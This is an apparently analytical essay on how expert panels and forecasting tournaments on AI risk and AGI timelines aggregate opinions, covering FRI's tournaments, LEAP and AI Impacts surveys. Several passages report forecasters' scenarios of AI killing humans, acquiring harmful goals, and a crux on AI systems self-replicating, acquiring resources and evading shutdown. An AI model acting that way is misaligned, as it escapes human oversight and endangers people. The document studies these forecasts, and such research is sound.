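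Nobody can measure how opinions changed between rounds, because the organisers asked no question twice and told the second-round panel about the first results only in general terms. They say they had too much material to present in full, wanted newcomers to be able to take part, and were not seeking consensus. This design put little pressure on dissenters, but it also meant that the experts never had to answer the best argument against their own position, which is the part of Turoff's procedure most likely to help a better-informed minority.

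Asking experts separately what they expected and what they wanted revealed a split. Only 14% thought it likely or very likely that governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, while 45% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. When asked whether such restrictions would be desirable, 48% said yes and 24% said no. Forecasts alone would not have shown that the experts disagreed about whether restrictions were desirable.

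In the second round, the experts also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. They rated the overall level of risk from AI similarly, but their comments showed that some were thinking of harm to society in the near to medium term and others of threats to human existence. An organiser who had asked only the outliers for reasons would have missed this difference, because there were hardly any outliers.

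Even in this study, averages hid some of the disagreement. The first-round panel ranked five priorities for governing AI. Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness, ranked as a single item, had the best average rank, 2.8, and Ojanen and colleagues call it the panel's foremost priority. But the middle half of its ranks ran from first to last, so at least about a quarter of the experts ranked it first and at least about a quarter ranked it last. Some of them may have misunderstood the question. Respondents complained that the ranking questions were difficult, and the organisers discarded another question because people had interpreted it in different ways.

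A proposal for a new international scientific body on AI had a similar result. Its average importance was 3.4 out of 5, in the middle of the five forums that the panel rated. A reader who saw only the average would think the proposal had lukewarm support, but the experts' ratings of it varied more than their ratings of any other item in the second round. The standard deviation was 1.57 points, out of a possible maximum of about 2. One respondent wanted Europe to spend 100 billion euros over ten years on an AI counterpart to CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

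Ojanen and colleagues also used a much looser criterion for consensus than the larger study. They combined the two most popular adjacent points on the scale and called the result high consensus if it reached 80%. On restrictions on larger models, 41% of the experts chose "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus that the outcome was "neutral to unlikely". This would have failed the larger study's test, which required more than half of the answers, or more than 60%, to be exactly on the median. Even the panel's view that AI would develop too fast for governments would have failed, because only 45% gave the median answer, although 81% called this likely or very likely.

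### When a reader needs one number

A government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to compare its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. The larger panel's mean estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, or about 12% with precautions. If such a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the precautions would be worth about $9.5 billion. The European study's results can't be used this way, because the share of experts who call an outcome likely or very likely, such as 81%, isn't the probability that it will happen, and different experts may mean different probabilities by "likely".

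A report that gives each cluster's probability loses less information than one that gives only an average. In the panel of ten from the start, eight experts put the chance of the event at 5% and two put it at 60%. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance is above 2%, both groups would buy it, and if the threshold is 70%, neither would, so the split doesn't matter in either case. If the threshold is 10%, the eight would refuse and the two would buy. The mean of 16% favours buying and the median of 5% favours refusing, so the organisers' choice of average would decide the matter. An official who saw both clusters and their reasons would have to decide for herself how much to trust the two experts who said 60%.

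## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its sequel

From June to October 2022, 169 people argued online about how likely humanity is to suffer a global catastrophe or die out by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised the tournament and paid them partly for persuading each other. Eighty of them were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or threats to humanity in general.

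FRI called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had four stages, much like the rounds of a Delphi. Clancy (2023) describes them in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which asks whether faster science is worth its dangers. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again. In the last stage, they saw what other teams had forecast and written, and could revise once more.

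Participants were only partly anonymous. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered the team as a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". The usernames hid an expert's academic rank, but participants could apparently still tell experts from superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he had dealt with.

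A minority could make its case at much greater length than in most Delphis. Team members answered each other directly, and each team wrote a rationale that summarised the arguments for different forecasts. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, puts the total written at more than five million words. On extinction from AI, doubters wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend the effort needed to kill them. Others wrote that an AI might use up resources people need, or make the planet too cold to live on.

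The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for rationales that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate. For later dates, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would forecast.

### Two groups, two medians

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The table gives the final medians. The AI figures come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the results with FRI. They count only the experts on AI.

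| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%), but the ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

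FRI had expected discussion to bring the groups together. Morris reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, such as human extinction from AI by 2100. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

A single pooled median would have hidden all this. The figures for AI extinction come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters (a few more than the headline count of 80). If everyone had given their own group's median, the pooled median would have been 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. If the group sizes had been reversed, it would have been 3%, the same as the experts'. The mean would have been 1.0% in the first case and 2.4% in the second. The published estimate of extinction risk would therefore have depended on how many people of each kind FRI recruited.

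The separate medians mattered when Clancy used the tournament's forecasts about engineered diseases to work out whether a funder should speed up science. The yearly extinction risk he derives from the experts' answers is 140 times the one he derives from the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, a funder who trusts the experts should not speed science up if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. A funder who trusts the superforecasters would have to value the future far more highly to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but readers who favour the experts can see what that choice implies.

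Each group's median hides dissent too. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the superforecasters' final median was 0.0001%.

The gap hardly matters for some decisions. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI work was underfunded.

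### Rewards for predicting other people

In 2022, the tournament could not award prizes for the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. Even the outcome in 2100 might reveal little about which group forecast better. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

FRI's substitute was *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, earning a higher score the closer these predictions came. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a purer form, in which the organisers split highly accurate forecasters at random into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, its best guess at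 the other's answer is what it would conclude from careful study itself, so both teams do best by looking for the truth.

The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that forecasters can do well without looking for the truth. If they all expect each other to say 1% because it is a round number, 1% wins, and nobody gains by doing the research alone. Karger and colleagues trace the method back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment in which newspaper readers win a prize for picking the faces that most other readers will pick. They propose ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, and they report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy are closely correlated, at least over short periods.

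Forecasters in the tournament could give unusual forecasts without losing the reward. Someone who put AI extinction at 25% could say so and still earn it by predicting 0.4% for the superforecasters. But using the scores to decide whose forecasts to trust would favour conventional answers, because an informed dissenter scores well only if she also realises that the others don't know what she knows. The people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania would have scored well because they expected to be outnumbered. An expert who wrongly assumes that everyone has seen the same test results would score badly, even if she is right about AI.

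Here is what happens to the AI medians for 2100 if one keeps only the fifth of each group that predicted other people best.

| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Best fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts' median for extinction falls by more than 90%, to below the median for all superforecasters, but it is now based on only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small group who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they could predict each other's views on AI well without knowing more about AI itself.

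*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, adds that people who believed strongly in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This is weak evidence against treating them as an informed minority of the Harrisburg kind. Someone who finds an argument convincing may well expect others to be convinced after hearing it for four months, and could misjudge their forecasts while still being right about AI.

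### Why neither side moved

If each group had found the other as credible as itself, both would have ended up between about 1% and 2% on AI extinction. The simplest explanation for why they didn't is that they never argued properly. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and McCluskey thought this spread the persuasion too thinly. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled that many notes looked hastily written and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time people had mostly forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast. McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causality. Pointing this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl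 helped, but McCluskey suspected that other doubts of the same sort never came up.

FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI (the "concerned") and 11 who were not (the "sceptics"). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned were all experts recommended by the effective altruism community, which treats threats to humanity's survival as a priority, and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the concerned a median of 31.

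The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants also said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

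More discussion, then, isn't enough to produce agreement. Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have done so (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). FRI also judged that each side could summarise the other's case well. One commenter disputed this, noting that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. FRI had picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so their views were probably harder to change than most people's.

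Another explanation is that the less worried side knows less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. FRI's sceptics had 80 hours to learn, and their estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 points. Lack of knowledge may therefore explain why a typical machine-learning researcher is unworried, but not why these sceptics were.

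Recruitment and dropout might explain why the tournament's experts and superforecasters started so far apart. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter cites dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. FRI could check this by looking at the first forecasts of those who left. Neither recruitment nor dropout would explain why the people who stayed ignored each other's arguments.

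Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when the result won't embarrass anyone for decades. They note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Someone who expects dangerous AI around 2045 should make extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The psychological explanation should also apply to the sceptics, who changed their forecasts just as little.

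The tournament's design may also have made the two sides less willing to change their minds. Superforecasters and experts spent the second stage in separate groups before meeting each other. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had led to "tribal stubbornness". This can't be ruled out in the smaller project either, because it also sorted people into two labelled camps. A fairer test would mix people from the start and never tell them who was on which side.

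In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee thought this would affect tournament participants much less, since the experts had mostly settled their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The answer format could explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters only if it distorted one group's answers much more than the other's.

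Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive would also keep the groups' forecasts apart. FRI's post-tournament survey makes it possible to check this, because it asked people to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much.

| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
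|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Fixing the date of AGI closes only a little of the gap between the groups, while allowing another hundred years closes much more. This suggests that the groups disagreed more about how soon AGI would become deadly after it arrived than about when it would arrive. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, and the wording differed slightly between the questions, so the exact ratios mean little.

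Participants also disagreed about risks other than AI. Those who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war too. Karger suggests that some people think the world is more fragile than others do. If that is right, arguments about AI systems address only part of their disagreement.

### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (presumably counting each date separately) had known answers. FRI scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and gave the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred. The first three rows are standard language model tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge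 and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, giving probabilities two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but only if the four results are independent. They largely reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected across the board, so the evidence is nearer to 3 to 1.

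Both groups were wrong about the Olympiad, and averaging their forecasts would not have helped, because any average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies between the two. If a few participants thought gold by 2025 was likely, the group figures don't show it.

Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green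 technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect special knowledge, or just a habit of expecting their own field to move quickly.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. This is the usual argument for averaging, and it holds on most of these questions. However, individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend, and even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. People who expect a quiet few years do well on such questions, which can't be used to identify someone who is right about a rare upheaval.

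FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

So the accuracy study vindicates neither camp. The superforecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress, some of them for a reason they had defended in the debate. McCluskey recalls that many of them took recent progress for the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But speed was only part of their case. When FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, which was still half the 2% that the experts gave without that assumption. For the worried experts to be right, AI would have to not only progress quickly but also acquire harmful goals and be able to overcome human resistance, and a mathematics medal isn't evidence about either of those.

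### The search for a question that would settle it

In the adversarial collaboration, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They forecast the answer to each one and estimated how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". FRI rated the questions on two measures. Value of information is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer, and value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the disagreement between two opponents.

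One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics told FRI that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. For their forecasts to be consistent, the far more likely "no" must lower their estimate only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.091%.

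A simplified calculation shows why even a good crux closes so little of the gap. Nobody can expect their own estimate to rise on average, because if they did they should raise it now. So if both sides think a "yes" equally likely, the gap they should expect afterwards is the gap they have today. It can be expected to narrow only if they disagree about what the answer will be. For an observer who puts the chance of a "yes" halfway between the two sides,

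expected narrowing = ½ × (q₁ − q₂) × (d₁ + d₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances of a "yes" according to the concerned and the sceptics, and d₁ and d₂ are how many points higher each side's estimate would be after a "yes" than after a "no".

For the sceptics, q₂ is 1% and d₂ is about 0.9 points. Suppose a concerned participant puts the probability of a "yes" at 21% and would be 10 points more worried after a "yes" than after a "no". The expected narrowing is ½ × 0.20 × 10.9, or 1.1 points. FRI found a similar result for one of its top cruxes, about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of opponents. To close 10 points of a 20-point gap, the two sides would have to disagree by something like 80 points about the next few years and have a combined shift of 25 points.

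They had no such disagreement. In the tournament, too, people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. FRI found that progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, two of the most common topics in public debate, were not strong cruxes. A result like the Olympiad medal could therefore prove many forecasters wrong without changing either camp's views much.

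The two sides also wanted answers to different questions. The concerned group mostly chose questions about whether researchers were learning to control AI, though a question about a declared war between major powers also ranked high, perhaps because such a war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one side's questions would often not change the other side's views. Several answers together might change views more than one would, but FRI couldn't say how much more because it hadn't asked how the questions were related. The question of whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk was highly informative for both groups, which suggests that some participants might change their minds if their peers did.

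Most of these questions resolve in 2030. The question about METR's findings can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. The sceptics could therefore see a reason to worry early, while the concerned won't be reassured until 2030.

### 2045 or 2450

The project did find a good deal of agreement once FRI stopped asking only about 2100. Both groups expected "powerful AI", which outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, by the end of the century, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or human well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned at 40%.

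These sceptics did not think AI was safe. If they had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2 percentage points would have fallen before 2100, roughly twenty times their forecast of existential catastrophe by then. They must have placed most of the danger later, or in outcomes less final than existential catastrophe. When FRI asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. An organiser who asked only about extinction by 2100 would have reported that one side saw a serious danger and the other saw almost none, although the same 22 people appeared to disagree only mildly when asked about the next thousand years.

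The two groups' dates rested on different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

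Commenters on FRI's summary disagreed about what this shows about the worried minority. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a long argument, because the other side can just point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another agreed, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that this one is too. That would follow if a sound argument of this type would have changed the sceptics' minds. But they say they give such arguments little weight and wait for real-world demonstrations, so they might well have rejected a sound one too, which makes their refusal to move weaker evidence against the minority's case than it looks.

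## Averaging forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. Their average is 2247, about two centuries from either. Panels on AI timelines usually collect more than one date from each panellist, which gives each a probability distribution over years. Organisers can average either the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, and their choice can determine whether the result reflects a minority who expect advanced AI soon.

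Suppose half a panel spreads its probability for advanced AI evenly over 2027 to 2037, and the other half spreads it evenly over 2050 to 2090. The organisers calculate the linear pool by averaging the panellists' probabilities that advanced AI will have arrived by a given date. For the start of 2035, the first half gives 80% and the second half gives 0%, so the pooled probability is 40%.

In quantile averaging, they pick a probability and average the dates. The fast half reaches 50% in 2032 and the slow half in 2070, so the averaged median is 2051. For any probability p between 0 and 1:

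fast half's date = 2027 + 10p

slow half's date = 2050 + 40p

averaged date = 2038.5 + 25p

This formula gives advanced AI no chance of arriving before mid-2038, although half the panel is certain that it will have arrived by 2037. It also puts 46% of the probability between mid-2038 and 2050, when nobody on the panel expects it to arrive.

The table shows what happens in a panel of ten as the fast camp shrinks. The last column uses the median, instead of the mean, of the panellists' dates at each percentile.

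| Fast and slow panellists | Linear pool, chance by 2035 | Linear pool, median date | Mean of dates, median | Median of dates, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 48% | 2035 | 2047 | 2032 |
| 5 and 5 | 40% | Anywhere from 2037 to 2050 | 2051 | 2051 |
| 4 and 6 | 32% | 2056 | 2054 | 2070 |
| 2 and 8 | 16% | 2065 | 2062 | 2070 |

Once the fast camp is a minority, the median of dates is the slow camp's forecast, whether there are four dissenters or one. The linear pool's probability of arrival by 2035 falls in proportion to the size of the fast camp. But an organiser who publishes only the pool's median date, 2065, loses most of that information, because the date looks like the forecast of a panel with no fast members.

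The linear pool is the better choice when the camps hold rival theories and a reader can't judge between them. If the half that expects advanced AI soon thinks current methods will lead to it, and the half that expects it later thinks a major discovery is missing, the linear pool gives a 40% chance by 2035. Neither theory implies a date in the 2040s.

Quantile averaging makes more sense when forecasters share a theory and differ only through error. Suppose two people extrapolate the same trend from slightly different measurements. One gets 2030 to 2040 and the other gets 2034 to 2044. Averaging their dates gives 2032 to 2042, which is as wide as each person's range. The linear pool runs from 2030 to 2044, so it adds the difference between the two forecasts to ranges that may already allow for it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing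 that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

In the example with two equal camps, the linear pool has a standard deviation of about 21 years and the quantile average has one of about 7. The second figure is the average of the two camps' own standard deviations, so the 38-year gap between their medians adds nothing to the uncertainty in the quantile average.

Experts on AI timelines seem to disagree more like people with rival theories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. It reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Such disagreement favours the linear pool, at least for a reader who wants the chance of advanced AI by a particular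 year.

### A panel that forecasts alone

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves, were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It pays everyone for taking part and offers prizes for accuracy and for good rationales.

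Panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's once FRI publishes the results. They don't go through further rounds on the same questions that month, so each wave has the strengths and weaknesses of a one-off survey.

FRI does repeat some questions. In the first wave, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. When it asked again nine months later, in Wave 8, the experts' mean had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The means rose only slightly, but 15% of the people who answered both times had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one.

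Recruitment could distort LEAP's results. Murphy and colleagues report that people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts FRI first set out to survey but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. FRI weights the answers to bring both groups closer to their original shares, and says this hardly changes the results. However, giving more weight to the company staff who responded helps only if their views are similar to those of the staff who didn't.

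### What 2039, 2050 and 2065 mean

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 8 from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes the milestone a little differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

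FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, 2050 isn't the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Combining the two median answers gives

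chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% around 2057. This is only a rough guide, because any given expert may not hold both median views, and possibly none does.

FRI doesn't explain in its summary of Wave 8 how it combined the experts' quartiles. The convention in the first three waves was to take the median across experts at each percentile, as in the last column of the table above. Murphy and colleagues warn that the resulting range "cannot be interpreted as a typical confidence interval". Wave 8 probably followed the same convention. If so, 2039 is the median of the experts' own 25% dates, and it would not change if the earliest tenth of the experts moved theirs from 2035 to 2027.

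The published quartiles therefore reveal very little about the linear pool. At least half the experts must put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25% or more, and at least half must put it at 25% or less. If one half says exactly 25% and the other says zero, the mean is 12.5%. If one half says 25% and the other is certain, the mean is 62.5%. Both panels would produce the same published date, and so would anything in between. (These figures ignore FRI's weights and, like the published dates, assume that AGI arrives before 2100.)

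The summary doesn't show how far individuals differed on AGI dates either, but answers to other LEAP questions suggest they differed a lot. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

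Murphy and colleagues give three ranges for the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median of the experts' lower quartiles was 9%, and the median of their upper quartiles was 28%. When FRI fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and pooled them linearly, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, about 40% wider than the range from 9% to 28%. A linear pool would probably widen the range of AGI dates too, giving more than a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and more than a 25% chance of arrival after 2065.

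The Forecasting Research Institute's next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, on possible benefits such as longer lives.

### Forecasting the panel's own vote

The AGI question also makes it harder for a minority to express its view, because AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel says so. An expert who expects it in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will take another five years to recognize it should answer 2040, so her answer combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about opinion. FRI chose this kind of question because nobody can look up whether AGI exists, and asking a panel is at least a definite procedure.

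FRI had trouble with this distinction in the first wave. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen. Someone could be certain what AI will be like in 2030 and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, because people will read the scenarios differently. titotal also thought that many panellists had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated.

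According to comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report and its announcement. The correction fixes the description but can't show what probability the panellists would have given for rapid progress. If some of them answered one question and some the other, the 23% average combines answers to two different questions.

### Two questions, sixty years apart

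AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about timelines since 2016, and its published averages are linear pools. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher who answered a timeline question gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event happening. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

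Two groups of questions were about full automation. One concerned "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so one might expect the two dates to be close.

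The table gives the dates from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the 2023 data.

| Question | How the answers were combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

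Sarma and colleagues give 2116 instead of 2110 for occupations, but with either figure the change of wording moved the 50% date by more than 60 years. The claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 uses the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the survey's two answers. Adamczewski also finds that people have reported this date far more widely than the one for occupations.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the researchers gave the year for a fixed probability, and the others gave the probability for a fixed year. For tasks, the median researcher in the first group put the 50% date 20 years away. In the second group, the median chance within 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. The typical 50% date for the same milestone was therefore about 2043 in the first group and about 2063 in the second. After combining the answers into distributions,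 Sarma and colleagues estimated the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years.

The mean of people's dates would have been useless with this data because a few people gave enormous numbers. For occupations, the median researcher put the 50% date 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Dates have no upper limit, so one answer can shift their mean by any amount, while one person among a thousand can shift a mean probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Adamczewski concludes that the median is the only usable average for these dates. The geometric mean of odds fails too, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year.

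The year 2843 in the table reflects a minority of researchers who expected slow progress. Most researchers were nearly certain that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2500, but enough others gave it a low probability to hold the mean down. Adamczewski's combined median, which these low answers don't pull down, reaches 80% by 2103, though part of that difference comes from including the answers about tasks. A linear pool thus preserves dissent at both the early and late ends, but the resulting range of dates is so wide that many readers will find it useless.

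Adamczewski used the median in his summary but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was much surer that organisers should publish the spread of opinion. For automation by 2048, his median is 20%, while the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%. On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 split into a large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Adamczewski's histograms show this split, which no average can represent.

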